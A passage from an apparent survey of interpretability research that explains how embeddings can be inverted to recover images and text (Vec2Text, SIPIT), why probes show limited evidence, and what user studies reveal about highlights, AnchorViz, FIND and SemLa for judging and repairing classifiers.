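Most of the methods so far need the source item because they involve highlighting it, deleting part of it or running it through the network again. But a company might delete its customers' reviews and keep only the vectors. The remaining option is then inversion, which means searching for an input whose vector matches the stored one.

For a bag of words, this search can find more than one matching text, as with the two reviews of Dr. Lee that had identical vectors. A program that chose the positive review because most reviews of doctors are positive would be relying on a prior, an assumption about which inputs are likely, not on anything in this reviewer's vector.

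### Rebuilding a photo

Priors matter even more for images, since many different grids of pixels can produce nearly the same vector. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, look for the image x that minimises

distance between f(x) and v + λR(x)

Here v is the stored vector and f(x) is the vector that the network computes for x. R(x) is the prior, which is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the software calculates how to change each pixel to reduce the total, then changes them all slightly.

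Suppose an image has only two pixels and its vector stores just their average brightness, which is 5. A prior that favours smooth images could use the squared difference between the pixels as R:

| Image | Average | R |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 100 |
| (10, 0) | 5 | 100 |

All three match the vector, which fixes the average, but the search will choose (5, 5) because the prior favours an even grey. If the original was (0, 10), the reconstruction has lost a sharp edge, even though its vector matches perfectly.

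Mahendran and Vedaldi's main prior also favours smooth patches, and another keeps the pixel values within a normal range. They applied the method to every layer of a network similar to AlexNet. Reconstructions from the early layers were nearly identical to the original photo. Those from the last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers compared with about 155,000 in the image, were rough. Some reconstructions of a flamingo contained several flamingos or parts of flamingos, at different positions and sizes. The vector evidently preserved what a flamingo looks like, but not exactly where it stood or how many there were.

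With a strong prior, the vectors of the last layer's reconstructions differed from the originals' vectors by an average of 8.5% of the typical distance between two photos' vectors. With a prior a hundredth as strong, the difference fell to 5.3%. But Mahendran and Vedaldi report that weakening the prior considerably produced images that barely resembled natural photos, so a close match between vectors doesn't mean that the image is right. Mahendran and Vedaldi also chose the prior's strength for each layer partly by looking at the results, which is part of the reason the reconstructions look natural.

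A second network can learn to reconstruct the data instead. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) recovered colours and rough outlines even from a classifier's predicted probabilities for each category. The prior is implicit in the second network's training. For example, if lemon is the most probable category, yellow is a good guess whether or not the probabilities contain any information about colour.

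### Guessing a text and correcting it

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a method for recovering text from its embedding, a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search engines often use these embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. Text can't change gradually from noise into a sentence as an image can, because there is nothing halfway between "great" and "rude", so Vec2Text makes a series of guesses instead.

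One network turns the stored vector into a first guess at the original text, such as "Dr. Lee was great". The software embeds the guess and compares its vector with the stored one. A second network receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version, perhaps "Dr. Lee was not great". The software then repeats the process with the corrected version. It can also keep several versions in each round and continue with those whose vectors are closest to the stored one.

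Morris and colleagues measured how often the result matched the original exactly, using up to 50 rounds and keeping several versions:

| Embedding model | Texts | Average length | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |

The first guess was never exactly right for the Wikipedia passages, so the corrections make a great difference. Passage length matters just as much. At 81 tokens most of the words were still correct, but a reconstruction that accurate can still omit a "not" and reverse the meaning.

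The similarity between the vectors does not reliably reveal such errors. It averaged 0.99 out of 1 for both the Wikipedia passages and the 81-token passages, although only 8% of the 81-token passages were recovered exactly. A similarity of exactly 1 would be good evidence that the recovered text is right, since two texts rarely have the same embedding, but at 0.99 the text may still contain a wrong word.

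Errors can also look plausible. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from hospital notes, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the extracts exactly. In one case, it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson", which someone without the original note would have no reason to doubt.

Later results vary with the kind of text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained Vec2Text for newer embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related requests but only 24.5% of general ones. Many of the health requests may have followed common patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of", which are easier to guess. If so, part of the higher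 rate comes from the network's prior, meaning what it learned about such requests in training, rather than from the vector.

None of these methods works from the vector alone. Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model to check its guesses and to create millions of training examples. Morris and colleagues estimate that embedding five million passages cost about $35 in 2023. Newer methods need fewer examples or none, but according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), they all require either access to the model or some texts paired with their vectors.

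Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the vectors reduced Vec2Text's word-overlap score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only about 2%. They had not adapted Vec2Text to the noise, so a method designed for noisy vectors might recover more of the text.

### Does every text have its own vector?

A bag of words can give different texts the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens in a large class of language models. A function is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. Here the input is a sequence of tokens and the output is the last token's vector in the final layer.

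For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its output is w² for one review and 2w for another. The outputs are equal only if w is 0 or 2. If the software picks w at random from a continuous range, the probability of picking either value is zero.

A real network has millions of weights or more, but the difference between two texts' vectors is still a very smooth function of them. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the points 0 and 2 on a line. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set. Training doesn't move them into it either, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

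The theorem is about the vectors inside the model, not the text it outputs, so different prompts can still get the same answer. This is easy to misread, and according to *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots to "disprove" the claim.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. BERT, which SAEfarer's news classifier uses, therefore falls outside the proof.
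- The network uses smooth functions. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, isn't smooth enough.
- The starting weights are random, and training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.
- The numbers have unlimited precision, which no computer provides.

The theorem also covers only the recovery of tokens. If the software lowercases the text or removes stop words before tokenizing, the original capitalization and the stop words can't be recovered from the vectors. The theorem also doesn't cover a sparse autoencoder's short list of active latents, which leaves out the reconstruction error.

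Computers round numbers, so two vectors that should differ slightly could end up equal. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two equal. This suggests that equal vectors are rare for ordinary prompts, but the test covered only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

Coarser rounding can cause collisions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the models' weights instead of the activations. Von Strauss also found that longer prompts tended to bring the pairs that were hardest to tell apart closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed.

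### Recovering the tokens one at a time

Proving that every text has its own vector doesn't provide a way to recover the text from its vector. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using the vectors at every position instead of only the last.

The first vector depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces that vector, which identifies the token. It then finds each later token the same way, keeping the tokens it has already recovered fixed. For example, after recovering "Dr. Lee was", it can try "very", "so" and "not" as the next word, and only "not" will produce the stored vector. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering 20 tokens takes at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 trials. In practice it takes far fewer,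 because SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

In GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so SIPIT can recover even very strange texts, whereas Vec2Text relies partly on having learned what texts are usually like.

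However, SIPIT needs much more access than Vec2Text. It requires the model's weights and the vectors at all positions of one layer, so someone who has stored only one vector per review can't use it. The theorem implies that the final vector alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work how to recover the text from it efficiently.

A small independent test supports the results. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published version of SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small and recovered them all. Their own method, which tests real tokens only at the end of each search, recovered 96. It had the most trouble with commas and common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together, and the least with names and technical terms.

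They also showed how to detect a mistake without the original text, by running each recovered token through the model and comparing the result with the stored vector. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated difference was roughly ten billion times larger if the recovery contained an error. Vec2Text's similarity scores don't distinguish correct recoveries from incorrect ones as clearly.

### Information the classifier may not use

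Suppose SIPIT recovers "Dr. Lee was not great" from the vectors inside a classifier that labelled the review positive. The recovery proves that the vectors contained the "not", but the word may not have affected the label. The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights, so that network's vectors identify every word even though it has learned nothing about reviews.

A tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) separates the two questions completely. It adds three numbers and has three hidden units. With the inputs 2, 3 and 4, their values are:

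| Hidden unit | What it computes | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First two inputs added | 5 | 0 |
| Second | All three inputs added | 9 | 1 |
| Third | Third input | 4 | 0 |

The output is 9. Anyone can read the third input perfectly from the third unit, but changing that unit's value would not affect the output.

Researchers often look for a particular property, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, instead of the whole text. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the network's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes can detect properties with high accuracy even when the network doesn't need them for its task. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the property.

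A better test is to remove the information and see whether the predictions change, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does. But this test can miss information that the network stores twice. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a case in which the probe relies on one copy and the network on the other. Removing the probe's copy leaves the predictions unchanged, even though the network uses the information.

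Recovering a text is also different from describing an activation in words. A language model might describe the last vector of the review as "a complaint about a doctor". This could be accurate, but it would fit thousands of other reviews and wouldn't show which words this reviewer chose. A recovered text can be checked by running it through the network and comparing the resulting vector with the original. Even an accurate description would produce a different vector, so checking it requires tests like FADE's.

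## Does seeing the source data help people judge or repair a classifier?

An accurate link between a feature and its source text is useful to someone checking a classifier only if it helps them do something, such as predict what the classifier will do with a new item, find its errors, repair it, or use it to make better decisions. A link that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. For example, an analyst who reads "not great" in a misclassified review has found an error, but they can't repair it without changing the features or the training data.

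The five students who tried SAEfarer found it fairly easy to use, but that doesn't show whether it helped them judge or repair a classifier. The original Rivelo paper had no user study, so it doesn't show this either.

### How readers misjudge highlighted words

A highlight can't help much if people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red. For each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been "to the model". The shades were actually random, so if longer words got higher ratings than shorter ones in the same shade, the difference had to come from the reader.

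A highlight's shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly understood the highlights. But ratings also rose with a word's length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ones. Schuff and colleagues suspect that readers were partly rating how important they themselves would consider a word. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

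In "Dr. Lee was not great", a reader might therefore rate "great" above "Lee" even when both are equally red. This bias is a problem because highlights are most useful when they fall on something that shouldn't matter, such as the email addresses in the newsgroup messages.

The effect of word length appeared again in a study of 25 German speakers and in a study of 60 people that used real scores from integrated gradients. The effect of sentiment did not recur in the study with real scores, and the German study did not test it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also reproduced the word-length effect, using texts from Wikipedia.

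When Schuff and colleagues showed importance as bars of the same width for every word, the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the colours to compensate for word length produced a different distortion. However, readers may not like bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), people reading systematic reviews of medical research rated the helpfulness of highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colours and 1.75 with bars, and bars caused the most frustration. The two studies may have drawn their bars differently, but designers shouldn't choose a format by popularity alone.

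### Predicting what activates a unit

The evidence that examples help people make predictions is strongest for images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of showing what activates a channel in Google's Inception network. The reference images were either photos with very high and very low activations or synthetic images made by software that adjusts the pixels to push the channel's activation as far as possible. After seeing one kind, participants had to say which of two new photos would strongly activate the channel.

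The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photos and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 23 people in a second experiment also did better with photos, with no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

These scores are close to the best people could achieve, because one of the new photos always had a very high activation and the other a very low one. Most photos lie in between, and choosing between them would be harder.

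Participants may also have got some answers right by elimination. If the photos with low activation all show corn, a participant can reject a new photo of corn without knowing what the channel responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the high-activation photos with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal very little about a unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another.

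Elimination can't fully explain the advantage of photos over synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single high-activation image and no low-activation ones, participants still did better with a photo (73%) than with a synthetic image (65%). The size of the advantage may have changed since then, because *VITAL* (2025) reports a 58-participant study in which synthetic images from a newer method were easier to understand than earlier ones.

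Colin and colleagues used a task that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw nine photos that strongly activated an SAE latent, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image. They then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photo. On a scale where chance is 50 and the best possible click scores 100, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled photos. People can evidently learn a good deal from these examples, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the photos from that of the heatmaps or the synthetic image.

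Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate how well they understood the latents. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe latents in writing. Participants were most confident about the latents from DINOv2, but their descriptions of those latents agreed the least.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which 174 participants saw two copies of the same photo, each with a different part covered. They had to choose the copy that would activate a unit more, which requires knowing which part of the photo matters to the unit. Their success depended on the network and the kind of synthetic image they had seen beforehand.

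All of these experiments concern units inside a network. Someone who knows that a channel responds to palm trees still can't say whether a palm tree will make the network label a photo "ox". Borowski and colleagues reported in 2020 that, among studies of explanations for a network's final decision, those with positive results slightly outnumbered those with inconclusive or negative ones.

### Errors that no highlight can mark

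Software that highlights active features can't mark a word that has no feature column, such as "brusque" in the doctor reviews. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) use the term "feature blindness" in *AnchorViz* for errors caused by a missing feature. To identify such an error, they add the misclassified item to the training data with the correct label and retrain. If the classifier still gets the item wrong, they count the error as feature blindness.

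A person reading the review can still notice "brusque", but first they have to choose that review from perhaps thousands. AnchorViz, an interactive map of a data set, is meant to help them choose. It shows each item as a dot inside a ring. The user places anchors on the ring, each representing a concept, and each dot moves towards the anchors whose concepts its item resembles.

For example, someone building a classifier for recipe pages might add an anchor for restaurant menus, which the classifier should reject. If a dot near that anchor has the colour for "recipe", the user can open the page. It might be from a catering company, a kind of page the user hadn't thought of and the classifier has no feature for.

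Suh and colleagues asked 16 employees of a large software company to look for errors in a classifier for cooking pages. The researchers had deliberately weakened the classifier by removing 25 of its 37 features and reducing each of the other 12 to a single term. It misclassified 25.5% of the 3,691 unlabelled pages, and nearly all of these errors occurred because it lacked the features needed to classify the pages correctly, a problem called feature blindness.

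In about 20 minutes, participants found an average of 41 errors. For 15 of the 16 participants, the pages they labelled had a higher proportion of errors than the pages chosen by any of three automatic methods. One of these methods, uncertainty sampling, chooses the pages with scores closest to the classifier's threshold. Almost half of the pages it chose were errors, but only 8.7% were feature blindness errors. A classifier with no feature for catering can be confidently wrong about a catering page, so uncertainty sampling would probably miss that page.

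The comparison favours the participants, however, because Suh and colleagues had asked them to label pages where they disagreed with the classifier. They could read a page and skip it if the prediction was right, which the automatic methods couldn't do. A fairer measure uses all the pages whose predicted label was the opposite of the nearby anchors' label, whether or not anyone opened them. For 12 of the 16 participants, these pages were more likely to be misclassified than randomly chosen ones.

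Finding these errors also didn't guarantee a better classifier than random sampling would produce. Suh and colleagues restored the original features and retrained the classifier with the pages each participant had found. Accuracy improved for every participant, and by more than with uncertainty sampling, but only three did better than random sampling.

In a second study, 14 people built classifiers for newsgroup messages from scratch, once with AnchorViz and once with uncertainty sampling and a keyword search. For messages about cars, average accuracy was 79% with either tool. For messages about guns, it was 69% with AnchorViz and 68% without it. People labelled an average of 26 messages with AnchorViz and 42 without it, but this didn't save time because each session lasted 20 minutes. Suh and colleagues didn't test the differences for statistical significance because the group was small.

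Both tools displayed the full messages, so the second study compares ways of choosing which messages to read. It can't measure the benefit of reading them. But most participants got their ideas for new features from messages they had read, and only one thought of a feature without a message to prompt it. This suggests the source text helps people notice what a classifier is missing.

### Repairing a network by switching features off

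*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested whether people could repair a text classifier by reading the phrases that activate its features. The classifiers were convolutional networks with 30 filters, each of which passes on only its highest score for a text. For each filter, the software displays a word cloud of the phrases that produced these scores in the training texts, with larger type for higher scores.

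Ten crowdworkers look at each cloud and say which class it suggests, if any. If the majority's answer differs from the class that the filter supports in the network, the software switches the filter off. The network's last layer then computes

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of filter values, W contains their weights for each class, and b contains the constants. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Q starts as a grid of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies their matching entries. Switching off a filter changes its column in Q to zeros. For example, a filter with the value 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "positive" normally adds 1 to that score, but adds nothing once it is off. Finally, the software retrains W and b on the original data and leaves the filters unchanged.

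Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first found that people could tell more useful filters from less useful ones by reading the phrases. They trained three networks on 500 restaurant reviews, ranked the filters by crowdworkers' ratings, and switched off ten at a time. The macro-F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.676 without the top ten and to 0.710 without the middle ten. It rose to 0.743 without the bottom ten, but this gain is small compared with the variation between the networks. For product reviews, switching off the bottom ten slightly reduced the score, but by less than switching off either of the other groups.

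This worked less well for another type of network, the BiLSTM, which reads text in both directions. On the restaurant reviews, switching off the middle ten features did more harm than switching off the top ten. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that their word clouds, which showed single words for these networks, may not have represented the features accurately.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether people can remove features that work only on the training data. One network learned to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and many of its prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The researchers used web pages about the two subjects to test how such a network does on text from a new source, which ELI5's developers had not done. They also trained networks on reviews of clothes and tested them on reviews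 of music.

| Training data | Test data | Filters off | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | Newsgroups | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroups | Web pages | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothes | Clothes | 6 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothes | Music | 6 | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The repair made the newsgroup networks slightly worse on familiar data but clearly better on the web pages. A developer who tested only on more newsgroup messages would have concluded that the repair had done harm. The clothes networks had no such obvious flaw, and the repair improved them only very slightly.

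These results are direct evidence of repair, but they show less clearly how much of the gain depended on people's choices. Switching off the same number of filters at random, then retraining, would have been a useful comparison. Another group could have judged the filters without seeing the phrases, to test how much the source text contributed.

### When the crowd made the bias worse

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias in two sets of networks. The first used short biographies to predict whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The second detected abusive messages, and tended to flag harmless messages about women as abusive.

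They measured bias by comparing the overall error rate with the rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women. Suppose a network wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages overall, but 15% of those that mention women and 8% of those that mention men. The differences from the overall rate are 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to a false-positive gap of 0.07. The false-negative gap is calculated the same way, using the rates at which the network misses abusive messages. Lower values mean less bias.

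| Task | Who judged the filters | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody (original) | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| | Crowdworkers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | One annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody (original) | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | Crowdworkers | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| | One annotator | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

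The crowdworkers' choices reduced gender bias in classifying surgeons and nurses but increased it in classifying abusive messages. Workers were told not to treat words about gender as evidence for either class. But many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", so the workers reasonably judged them relevant to abuse and left them on. The retrained network may then have relied on those filters even more.

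Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to switch off every filter with prominent phrases about gender, even if the phrases were also abusive. This reduced both gaps but lowered macro-F1 by 0.04. The result depended on the rule people used to judge the phrases, so seeing them wasn't enough by itself. A filter that mixes two concepts is also hard to repair because it can only be switched on or off.

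Sparse autoencoders might help by splitting a filter that responds to both abuse and gender into separate latents, but people would have far more to review. Collecting ten answers for each of 30 filters takes 300 answers, while doing the same for SAEfarer's 6,144 latents would take 61,440. Someone would first have to select a small number of latents.

### What expert feedback can establish

Many tools have only expert feedback to support them. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes SemLa, a tool for classifiers with many similar labels. SemLa maps texts by their vectors, so that texts the model treats as similar are close together. It also shows words that are common in one area of the map but rare elsewhere. If a user selects a text, SemLa links its words to words in two other texts, one with the same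 label and one with a different label.

Battogtokh and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts banking requests into 77 kinds. It had confused requests for a spare card with questions about the charge for topping up by card. The map and the links between words suggested that the word "card" caused the confusion. This diagnosis is plausible, but they don't report deleting or replacing the word to see whether the label changes.

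Six experts took part in two rounds of interviews, with three in the first and five in the second. They tried set tasks with SemLa and rated it. In the second round, their average ratings for how well it met their needs were between 4.8 and 5 out of 5. But the lead expert had helped decide what SemLa should do, and three of the five people in that round came from the same company team. Nobody measured how many errors the experts found, or compared SemLa with the spreadsheets and other tools they normally used.

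The interviews are still useful evidence of what developers need. Experts in the first round asked for a way to compare two models, so Battogtokh and colleagues added one, and five participants later specifically praised it. A controlled experiment with a fixed interface might not have revealed that need. But the ratings can't establish that people find more errors with SemLa or repair classifiers better.

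None of the experiments with FIND, AnchorViz or SemLa measured whether people make better decisions with a classifier's help. To measure this, researchers could ask people to identify fake reviews in three conditions: alone, with the classifier's prediction, and with both the prediction and highlighted words. If their accuracy were 70% alone and 80% in both of the other conditions, the prediction would have helped but the highlights would have added nothing. The researchers would also need to measure accuracy separately on reviews the classifier got wrong, because highlights might make a wrong prediction more convincing.

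In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for this same task, most participants judged word highlighting negatively. One wanted a short note next to each highlight explaining its relevance. Some participants used the explanations to judge the review itself, while others took them as an account of what the classifier had considered. A person who confuses the two could treat a highlighted word as evidence that the review is fake, when it shows only that the classifier relied on that word.
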